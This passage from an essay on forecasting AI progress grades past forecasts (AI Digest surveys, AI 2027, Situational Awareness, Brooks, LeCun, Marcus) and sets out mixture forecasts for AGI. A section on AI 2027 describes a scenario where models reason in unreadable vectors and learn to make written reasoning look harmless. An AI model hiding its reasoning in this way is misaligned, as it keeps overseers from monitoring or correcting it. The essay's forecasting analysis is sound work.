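Genewein and colleagues would object to the third row of the mixture because they consider true paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict. They think this path to more capable AI is harder to forecast than the growth of computing power. They advise studying the limits that apply to intelligent systems of any design, rather than ignoring paradigm shifts.

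The difficulty of predicting a paradigm shift depends partly on how the term is defined. Under one definition, a change is an "evolution" if a very large community is already working on it with frontier-scale models, and a "paradigm shift" is something more dramatic, such as a completely new architecture or way of training. A promising design then stops being a candidate for a shift as more people take it up, so the remaining shifts are bound to be ones few people see coming. Yet the examples given of possible shifts include analog computing, brain-like chips and explicit world models, all of which a forecaster can already place on a ladder of evidence. If a shift instead meant that a new design displaced the current one, regardless of who had worked on it beforehand, forecasters would have more shifts to predict.

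A forecaster can include a shift in the forecast without knowing what it will be. The mixture needs only the weight of that branch and the chances within it. There is a thin record on which to base the weight. The chances within the branch are much less certain because they depend on the size of a gain that nobody has seen, and here the objection is largely right. But errors in them have a limited effect on the overall forecast. If the chance that an upward shift takes the horizon past 10,000 hours is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the overall forecast stays between 7% and 13%. Leaving the branch out because it's unpredictable would give about 5%, which is harder to defend.

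The reply works only for effects that show up in the quantity being forecast. A time horizon wouldn't show that a new model reasons in internal vectors that people can't read, though this could be the most important thing about the model for a safety researcher. She would need to ask a separate question about it, and that question would have to name the change.

Genewein and colleagues also expect shifts mostly in response to the current approach reaching its ceiling. If so, signs of a stall should raise the forecaster's probability of a new architecture, though probably only slightly over two or three years. A stall that became obvious in late 2027 would send money and people towards other designs, but past ideas took between one and seven years to go from a first paper to a leading model, so most new designs would arrive after 2028.

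## Checking the record: forecasts of capability

The weights in a mixture forecast are judgments, so it helps to know how well people have predicted AI progress in the past. The fullest record comes from AI Digest, a publication that explains AI to the public. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered its survey about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes.

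Most of the forecasters came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every job by 2030, so as a group they expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

| Question | Start | Start, with o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
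|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
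| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the others were within about 20 points of the actual scores. But a forecast can be close to the final score and still be far off on the change. The median forecast for Cybench implied a rise of 27 points, and the actual rise was 47. For SWE-bench Verified, it implied a rise of 16 points from o3's score, and the actual rise was 9. Percentage scores also can't exceed 100%, which limits how far anyone can underestimate them.

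Differences of a few points mean little here. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems.

### How much o3 helped

OpenAI announced results for o3, a reasoning model, while the survey was open. Of the 413 forecasters ranked in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. On FrontierMath, the early group's median was about 30% below the eventual score and the later group's was about 10% above it. The combined median of 40% was so accurate partly because the two errors offset each other.

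The o3 announcement also revealed much of the rise that forecasters had to predict. It raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, more than half of the rise over the whole period. Epoch AI, whose own tests decided the outcome, never measured o3 above 18.7%, and with that score o3 accounts for 43% of the rise. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 accounted for nearly two-thirds of the rise, and forecasters still predicted too high a score.

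o3 gave forecasters little or no help on the other three benchmarks. Their forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. That is a decent record, though less impressive than it first looks in the table.

The early group's error on FrontierMath is the closest the survey comes to testing forecasts across a change of method. OpenAI had previewed o1 that September, so the new way of training was already public, but the early group had not yet seen what it could do on this benchmark. Their forecasts, made only a year ahead, were too low by almost a third.

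### Revenue and other effects

The median forecaster expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached. AI Digest's starting value was part of the problem, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Treating the $4.7 billion as a year-end figure, the forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and from the correct start it grew 4.75-fold. The error splits into two factors:

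$$\frac{30.4}{16}=\frac{6.4}{4.7}\times\frac{4.75}{3.4}\approx1.36\times1.40=1.9$$

The outdated starting point and the unexpectedly fast growth therefore contributed about equally. Many forecasters wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point.

AI Digest also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, no better than saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, and the ratings are partly a company's decision. But Epoch AI thinks forecasters did misjudge the weapons question, because they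 didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help.

Forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future. In the story, AI companies automate their own programming in 2027 and reach superintelligence within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo led the project, and his colleague Eli Lifland worked on most parts of it. They included enough numbers to check the story against events, and the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports the first check.

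The group measures "pace", the speed of real progress relative to the story. If a quantity takes eight months to reach the level that the story gives it after four, its pace is 0.5. The overall pace in 2025 was about 0.65.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
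| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon for coding at 80% reliability | – | Pace of 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI ("uplift") | – | Pace of 0.17 |
| Computing power | – | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the group had published a graph with a mistake in it. Actual progress was slightly ahead of the curve that the underlying model should have produced, and well behind the published curve.

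The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averages within categories such as computing power and revenue, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the mean is 0.75 and the median 0.84. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. That's a fair reason, but 0.65 is still a rough summary.

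In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9, but it had also changed its method. It dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and split the estimate of uplift in two. Some of the increase is real, because revenue and valuations had meanwhile reached or passed the levels in the story, but the two totals alone don't show how much.

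The August review also covers some clear misses. The group's largest numerical error was in its forecast of how prominent AI would become in public opinion. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority, but as far as the group knows, neither has happened.

### What the grades leave out

The blog Second Thoughts objected that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and had the worst grade. In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that the 0.17 reflects a revised estimate of uplift at the start. Suppose the story had AI speeding up research by 10% at the beginning of the year and 20% at the end, and the true figures were 2% and 12%. Uplift would have risen by 10 points, as predicted, but measured from the story's starting point of 10%, it would have risen by only 2, a pace of 0.2.

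This reply answers the criticism that progress was six times too slow, but it doesn't make the forecast right. Later events in the story depend on the size of the uplift, and the group accepts that uplift is behind schedule. Lifland adds that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade compares one estimate with another.

A more serious objection is that the predictions tested so far were the easy ones. Scott Alexander, who rewrote drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more readable, makes this point on his blog Astral Codex Ten. As the wiki page *AI 2027* quotes him, the early predictions mostly extended benchmark trends, while the later ones rest on a disputed theory about AI that improves itself. Accurate predictions for 2025 are therefore weak evidence for the leap predicted for 2027. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before any such leap, but thinks only people who look carefully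 will find it.

Some of the text can't be graded. One reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that no measurement exists of whether a model is "aligned" (whether it has the aims its developers intended), so the claim that a model is aligned can't be disproved until something goes badly wrong. The group also marked as correct several descriptions that it admitted were already true when it published them.

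### Stories as forecasts

Kokotajlo had used the same method in 2021 for *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year up to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo has since acknowledged one miss, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The success is impressive over five years, but Collier interviewed him because his story had held up, and people whose 2021 stories turned out badly wrong are less likely to be interviewed.

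Kokotajlo told Collier that he had tried to write a plausible continuation for each year and was never confident of every detail. Even if a story has twenty independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, although the expected number of correct details is 18. It therefore makes sense to grade a scenario by how many of its details held and how fast events moved, rather than by whether the whole story came true.

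Such a specific forecast gives readers something definite to disagree with. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Filan, Lifland says vague statements are more likely to be true, but working out a specific course of events is useful even when it is unlikely. For example, the team made itself choose a particular set of goals for its fictional AI, although it gave that choice only a 10% or 20% chance. Lifland also admits that many readers fixed on the year in the title, a drawback unrelated to accuracy.

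He describes a subtler problem with stories built from likely events. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the likeliest event will leave it out every month. But the chance of at least one such event in two years is $1-0.97^{24}$, or 52%. A writer can miss a new leading architecture in the same way. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few surprises for this reason.

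*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is more an argument than a story. It predicted AGI by 2027, enormous investment in computing power and an arms race between the United States and China. Two years on, people who have graded it disagree about its worst mistake.

- *How did Leo do* (2026) is a scorecard from March 2026 whose analysis is mostly the work of Anthropic's model Claude. It gave revenue as the clearest miss, because he had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure available was $60 billion. A reader objected that this was within a factor of two and that the deadline hadn't arrived.
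- Another reader, who keeps a scorecard of his own, chose the claim that open models would fade. He puts the best Chinese ones only three to six months behind the leaders.
- Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counts eight correct predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight wrong ones about politics and the economy.

The totals don't mean much, because the number of predictions in an essay that long depends on who is grading it. Dubach more usefully divides the predictions by subject, arguing that a vivid, dated story works well for things that follow steady curves, such as the effects of scale or total investment, and badly for elections and other politics. *AI 2027* has the same pattern so far, with reasonable numbers for computing power and revenue and a poor forecast of China's government. A forecaster can therefore use a scenario's capability curve without accepting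 its political predictions.

### Forecasts that ran for nearly three years

Nearly all these grades cover a year or two. The best evidence on forecasts two to three years ahead comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, with 169 participants that included specialists and superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

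However, both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that language models scored far higher than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The forecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared, and the period they were forecasting also included the first reasoning models. The three misses should count as little more than one, because the same few models caused all of them.

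The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel may be making a similar mistake. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was the pace before 2024. At the four-month pace of the most recent data, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours.

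The experts' longer forecast implies even slower progress. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean one doubling in about three years. Some experts may have good reasons to expect a severe slowdown, but people may also just assume that an impressive-sounding milestone is a few years away.

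Skilled forecasters can underestimate AI progress even over a few months. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, she thought this was clearly too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects notable predictions and checks them each year, found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. It acknowledges that its sample isn't fair, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. The tournament didn't select for striking predictions, so it is the better guide to what a careful person would have got wrong.

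### Intervals that were too narrow

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Carlini (2024) invited readers of his website in November 2024 to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question was what percentage of human entrants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat.

*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed, before any answer was known, that the readers were overconfident. On the programming question, no value from 0 to 100 lay inside more than half of their ranges, so at most half of the readers can be right, when 90% should be. Any reader could have been certain of being right by answering "0 to 100". Carlini found the same overconfidence across all his questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

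The AI Digest forecasters did much better with their 80% intervals. On average over the six questions in the table and the one about public concern, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome. But only about a third of the forecasters gave intervals, and they were probably the more careful ones. They were also forecasting only a year ahead and had recent benchmark scores to start from. Everyone's interval for a question is checked against the same outcome, so seven questions are too few to show that the group is well calibrated. The low figure for revenue is a better warning for longer forecasts, because revenue can keep growing after benchmark scores can't rise much further.

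### Which errors to correct

As with time horizons, an error in speed compounds, unlike an error in the starting level. In the revenue forecast, each contributed a factor of about 1.4 after one year. If both errors continued for two and a half years, the starting level would contribute 1.36 and the speed $1.40^{2.5}$, or 2.3. Together they would make the forecast too low by a factor of about three.

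Cotra's earlier long-range forecast, known as Bio Anchors, shows how large the effect can be. According to Alexander's review of it, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. The resulting gap is a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 8 after two and a half.

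The forecaster can easily fix errors of level by checking the date of the starting value and making sure that the same test, run by the same people, will decide the outcome. For a forecast of two to three years, she should worry most about speed. The one-year record is mixed, since forecasters overestimated the speed of progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, but the tournament, Bio Anchors and Cotra's newest forecast all suggest leaning towards faster progress. She can do this by giving the recent, faster trend at least as much weight as the old one, as the example mixture did. Raising the final number afterwards would count the same evidence twice.

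AI's effects on the world need their own forecasts. People underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, and the AI Futures Project overestimated uplift, so no single adjustment would have corrected all three errors.

A good score on one-year forecasts for 2025 is also little evidence that a forecaster's view of 2029 is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every job by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on average, but the difference could easily be chance.

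Grading forecasts after one year can be unfair to those that are merely early. The State of AI Report, which makes predictions every year, said in 2023 that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later, but the prediction then came true. Graded after three years, it might have counted as a success.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. It closed in January, and they can't score it until the year ends. Longer forecasts take much longer to score. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had commissioned in 2019. After about four years, 42 still had no unambiguous answer.

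## Checking the record: forecasts of new architectures

Nobody has run a survey or tournament on architecture like the ones on test scores and revenue. Apart from the Frankle–Rush wager, the record consists of remarks by a few prominent people. Almost none of them gave a probability, and several have graded their own forecasts.

### Brooks and the "next big thing"

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) made forecasts on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and had published papers, and that many other candidates would fail before it emerged.

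In January 2024 Brooks said his forecast had come true. He identified the next big thing as large language models, which he thought had clearly arrived by March 2023, and the key paper as *Attention Is All You Need*, from June 2017. He admitted he had been lucky on both counts, in comments reprinted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) describes him as fighting hype "one successful prediction at a time".

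Brooks has a reasonable case for his scoring. In January 2022, before the outcome was known, he explained that he meant whatever would replace deep learning as the "go to hot topic in AI". He listed earlier hot topics and noted that neural networks had been one three times. On that reading, a new kind of neural network can qualify, and language models did become the hot topic.

The dates were also a real risk. If big things arrive at a constant rate $r$ a year, the chance that the next one after January 2018 comes in the five years from 2023 to 2027 is

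$$e^{-5r}-e^{-10r}$$

Someone guessing without any insight would have been right at most 25% of the time, a maximum reached when major developments happen about once every seven years.

The case against Brooks rests on the same post from January 2022. The candidates he saw were transformers, foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular uses) and unsupervised learning. He called them all derivatives of deep learning and wrote that if they were all he got, he would "probably have to give [himself] a bad grade". This is the closest the prediction comes to having resolution criteria, and he wrote it before he knew the outcome. Large language models are transformers and foundation models, so he failed by that standard.

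A year later Brooks pointed out that ChatGPT had much more mechanism than a plain deep network, and that one might even call it neuro-symbolic, a mixture of neural networks and explicit symbols. But ChatGPT became a sensation mostly because of what its network had learned.

Two other parts of the prediction look weaker. He had said that claims made before 2023 wouldn't pan out, but the transformer, which was on his own list in January 2022, did. The part about published papers was hard to get wrong, because almost any technology builds on some earlier paper that someone can call the key one. If he had chosen the first GPT, from June 2018, as the key paper instead of the transformer, he would have missed by six months.

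He was right that something big would come and roughly right about when, although ChatGPT appeared a month before the period he had predicted. He was wrong that it would go beyond deep learning, at least in the sense he meant in 2022. He also knew that the paper already existed but didn't find it. In January 2021, three and a half years after the transformer was published, he saw no real candidates.

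In July 2026 Brooks cut his tables down to the predictions and their dates. Readers of only the latest version will see the success but not the remark about a bad grade. But he has left the old posts online, which makes it easier to dispute his scores than most forecasters do.

### Four speeds

Brooks says his predictions were really about speeds, which people confuse, and he sets out four of them in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026).

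| What is moving | How long it takes | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from idea to solid laboratory result | 10–20 years, sometimes far longer | Artificial neurons: first model in 1943, deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 |
| Hype | No figure | "AI agents" went from no bus adverts in San Francisco in mid-2025 to nearly all the AI adverts a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
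| Change to the whole economy | Over 50 years | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

He thinks people often make the mistake of seeing a research result, absorbing the hype and expecting the economy to change at the speed of the hype. His own forecast of a "generally agreed" big thing was mostly about the second row. A leading language model used the transformer within a year of the architecture's publication, but the transformer took nearly six years to gain the general recognition he was predicting.

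Brooks's research figure seems to conflict with the lags of one to seven years between an idea's first paper and its use in a leading model. They differ partly because his figure includes the false starts before anyone has a paper worth citing. Brooks also describes a "gold rush" after the laboratory result, when major tweaks to the same idea arrive every six months. Language models are in that phase now. So a forecaster looking two to three years ahead can accept his long timeline for completely new foundations and still expect fast progress in what the systems can do.

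Brooks's deployment figure is harder to accept for AI. He measures Linux's deployment up to its adoption by Microsoft, a competitor. That is a very late endpoint, since by his own account every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold in 2025, which is much faster than his examples, though it isn't deployment at scale in his sense. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different". He may be right, but he offered no measurement to support his answer.

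### LeCun's new paradigm

At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, forecast "a new brand or paradigm for AI architectures" within three to five years. According to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he said language models lacked four capabilities that intelligent behaviour needs: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. He thought the successor would probably not be "generative" in today's sense, because predicting video the way language models predict words was "completely intractable".

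TechCrunch's report of the same session includes a bolder claim, that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. This is much easier to test than the claim that a new paradigm would "emerge", which could happen in a few laboratories while everyone went on using language models.

His range runs from January 2028 to January 2030, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until the later date. The weak version also needs very little insight, because the base rates used earlier already give a 63% chance ($1-e^{-5\times0.2}$) of some shift in method, architecture or hardware within five years. The chance of a new leading architecture in that time is 28%.

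He has since become more insistent, and he has more at stake. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, a well-funded world-model company. At Davos two months later, he called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" and said world models would be the next AI revolution, as reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). In July, he told an audience in Paris that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He held the same view before he had a company to promote, so his financial interest doesn't discredit it.

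The evidence on LeCun's four abilities is mixed. On reasoning and planning, it counts against him. The best time horizon had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, and it is hard to see how a system could do half a day's engineering without some form of planning. LeCun might answer that this isn't planning with a model of consequences. He told the Davos audience in 2026 that he couldn't imagine agents without such a model.

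His view on memory has support from people who disagree with him about much else. Brooks, who predicted in 2018 that a conversational agent with long-term context would be in use by 2025, now thinks language models will need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and Kahn reports that Hassabis named long-term memory and continual learning among the gaps. His company sells language models, so his doubts deserve some extra weight.

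World models have advanced in 2026, but two of the new ones generate video, the approach LeCun said would have to be abandoned. Odyssey opened Odyssey-3 to the public in October. Inc. Russia reports that the company used it to control robot arms after only a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and that the arms recovered from failed grips although the demonstrations contained none. In November, a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal representation of a scene and then turns them back into video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). If these models succeed, LeCun will have been right that world models were needed but wrong about how to build them.

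They are also far from replacing anything. Odyssey advertised a score of 66.1 on a test of physical behaviour, but that score came from a single run in which it picked one of eight videos for each task. The test's rules require four runs, and the average without the picking was 63.4. LeCun's own approach has fewer public results. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in May supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. In September an AMI vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article.

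### Who foresaw reasoning models?

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. Many people now say that they saw it coming, so only dated statements count.

| Date | Who | What they said | Months before o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo, in *What 2026 Looks Like* | In 2025, developers build a large pretrained model into a bigger system and train the whole by reinforcement learning to act as an agent | 37 |
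| June 2023 | Demis Hassabis, to Wired | Google's coming Gemini model would combine language models with strengths of AlphaGo | 15 |
| July 2023 | Noam Brown, on joining OpenAI | He would try to generalise the way game programs gain from thinking before each move, even if answers cost 1,000 times more | 14 |
| November 2023 | Reuters | An OpenAI project called Q* could solve school-level mathematics, and some staff thought it might be a breakthrough | 10 |
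| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | A little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, check their work and think for far longer | 3 |

Brown's statement is the most specific about the mechanism. He argued that a minute of computation per move had improved a Go program as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training would have, and he accepted that a general version would be slow and expensive. But he said only that it might work "one day". He then helped to build o1, so his statement was as much a research plan as a forecast. Aschenbrenner came closest to describing the finished product, but he published two months after leaving OpenAI and only three months before o1 came out.

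Kokotajlo's statement is the only one in the table made more than two years ahead. He got the year nearly right and the training method broadly right, five months before the first well-known paper on chain of thought. However, his example was an AI that played the board game Diplomacy, and he didn't describe a model that writes out a long argument before answering. Hassabis had the right idea but expected it in Gemini, and the version Google released that December was not a reasoning model.

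These five statements are easier to pick out now than they were in early 2023, when many other ideas also looked promising. That January, Brooks observed that lots of people seemed to be converging on neuro-symbolic AI as the answer to what language models lacked. Anyone who followed that consensus would have backed the wrong candidate. The public clues still justified raising the estimated chance of a shift about a year in advance, mostly because of what people inside the laboratories said they were working on, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted its date in 2022.

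### Hidden reasoning and memory in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes unusually specific forecasts about model design. In the story, the leading company's model learns continually from January 2027, with new weights every day. In March 2027 the company adds "neuralese", which lets the model reason in internal vectors and store long-term memory in the same form, so people can no longer simply read its thoughts. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain the timing in a note, saying that they knew of no leading company using such methods in April 2025 but expected the tradeoff to look much better by April 2027.

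None of these forecasts is due yet. As of late November 2026, no leading developer has announced a model that does its main reasoning in vectors, or one whose weights change every day in use. The best-known public example of vector reasoning is still the small puzzle-solver BDH-CQ. Today's assistants carry information between conversations mostly as written notes and stored chats that the model rereads, which is nearly the opposite of what the story describes.

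A strict judge would score the vector prediction at the end of March 2027, 23 months after the scenario appeared. A more lenient one would allow for the rest of the story having unfolded more slowly than written. At 0.65 to 0.9 of the story's speed, 23 months become 26 to 35, so neuralese would arrive between about June 2027 and March 2028.

Even then, the forecast will be difficult to score, because a company could adopt the method without disclosing it. The note also lists substitutes that would serve the same role in the story, such as models that think in an artificial language or learn to make their written reasoning look harmless. Including these makes the story more robust but also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. To its credit, the team accepts that the story would be importantly different and more hopeful if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest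 English.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus published his best-known forecast, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus in March 2022. He suggested that larger models might already be near diminishing returns, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with symbols. The claims below come from that essay and his later posts.

| Claim | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from larger models may be close to its limit | March 2022 | Wrong about capability; partly right about pretraining |
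| 2024 will bring seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | March 2024 | Right |
| 2024 will bring no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | March 2024 | Right about GPT-5; doubtful about the advance |
| 2024 will bring no robust solution to hallucinations (confident false statements) | March 2024 | Right |
| AI needs neuro-symbolic designs | March 2022 | No date, so it can't fail |
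| Work on world models and neuro-symbolic systems will grow in 2026 | December 2025 | Right for world models, but easy |

The first claim matters most. The tournament forecasts made later in 2022 turned out too low for language models, which is hard to reconcile with deep learning hitting a wall. From 2025, the gains came less and less from pretraining, so Marcus would have a decent case if he had predicted diminishing returns from pretraining alone. But anyone who used the essay to forecast what AI could do by 2025 would have been badly wrong.

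In one of his arguments, Marcus also mixes up the speeds that Brooks distinguishes. A prominent researcher had said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, and Marcus points out that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist. That is a good criticism of a forecast about deployment, but it is weak evidence about whether the next model would be much better than the last.

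His forecasts for 2024 show how a forecaster's score can depend on which event he chooses to predict. He correctly predicted that OpenAI would not release GPT-5 that year. But he had been watching for GPT-5 as a sign of progress, and OpenAI previewed o1 instead, in a year when progress sped up.

The neuro-symbolic prediction has become easier to satisfy over time. In July 2025 Marcus argued that models such as o3 had vindicated it, because they write and run ordinary computer code to solve problems. His argument has some merit, since running code is symbolic by any normal definition. But the developers added tools to a transformer, and readers in 2022 would probably have expected a different kind of system. Brooks had also predicted something beyond deep learning, and he later suggested that ChatGPT, a product of deep learning, might count as neuro-symbolic.

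### How much a record like this can show

A run of successes in forecasts this loose is weak evidence of skill. If a lenient judge has a 60% chance of marking each forecast correct, even a forecaster with no insight will get at least four out of five about a third of the time. These forecasts also aren't independent, because most of the scores depend on a single development, the success of language models since 2022.

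The record is mild evidence against trusting forecasts that name the next architecture. Marcus backed neuro-symbolic systems and LeCun backs JEPA, and neither approach leads today. Brooks did better in 2018 by declining to say what the next big thing would be.

Better-kept records would help less than one might hope. The 15 years from 2012 to 2026 contain only six separate periods of two and a half years, and in just one of them did a new architecture for language appear that went on to take over. Imagine that one forecaster had given every period a 15% chance of such an event and another had given 30%. The odds in favour of the first would be

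$$\frac{0.15\times0.85^5}{0.30\times0.70^5}\approx1.3$$

That is almost no evidence either way, even with perfect criteria and honest scoring. If the true rate were 15%, the odds would typically take about 38 such periods, or 94 years, to reach ten to one.

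## Applying the method to general and superintelligent AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to forecast than a time horizon because nobody knows whether more work on present methods will produce it. A forecaster can put this doubt into the forecast as a number. If $s$ is her probability that present methods are enough, her chance of AGI by a date $T$ is

$$P(\text{AGI by }T)=s\,P(\text{by }T\mid\text{present methods suffice})+(1-s)\,P(\text{by }T\mid\text{a shift is needed})$$

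This is a mixture forecast with two branches, weighted by the probability $s$ that present methods suffice. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance by the end of 2029 is 50% if present methods suffice and 5% if they don't. The first has $s=0.7$ and gets 36.5%, while the second has $s=0.2$ and gets 14%, even though they may have extended the same trends in the same way.

The 5% is low because two things have to happen in about three years. If a new leading architecture has a 20% chance of arriving in time, and then a 25% chance of supplying what was missing and leading to AGI before the deadline, the combined probability is 5%.

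If 2029 ends without AGI, Bayes' rule lowers the first forecaster's $s$ from 0.7 to 0.55 and the second's from 0.2 to 0.12, so they would still disagree widely.

It's easy to misuse the formula, because "present methods" is vague. The first forecaster's beliefs might look like this in more detail:

| What AGI turns out to need | Weight | Chance by the end of 2029 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
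| The present recipe, scaled up | 0.1 | 80% | 8% |
| The recipe plus additions such as continual learning | 0.6 | 45% | 27% |
| A different foundation | 0.3 | 5% | 1.5% |

If she decides that only the first row counts as present methods, $s$ drops to 0.1. Her beliefs haven't changed, so the total should still be 36.5%, and the chance in the other branch has to rise from 5% to about 32%. If she lowers $s$ but leaves that chance at 5%, the total falls to 12.5%. Someone who takes $s$ from a survey question about "scaling up current AI approaches" could easily make this mistake, since some of the people who answered "unlikely" may expect modest additions to be enough.

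### Three groups of experts

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort expert views into three groups, one of which covers a wide range.

| Group | Examples | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the writers of *AI 2027* | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates | Yann LeCun; Gary Marcus at the sceptical end | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s, or the 2050s and later for sceptics |
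| Economic sceptics | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later, whenever AGI comes |

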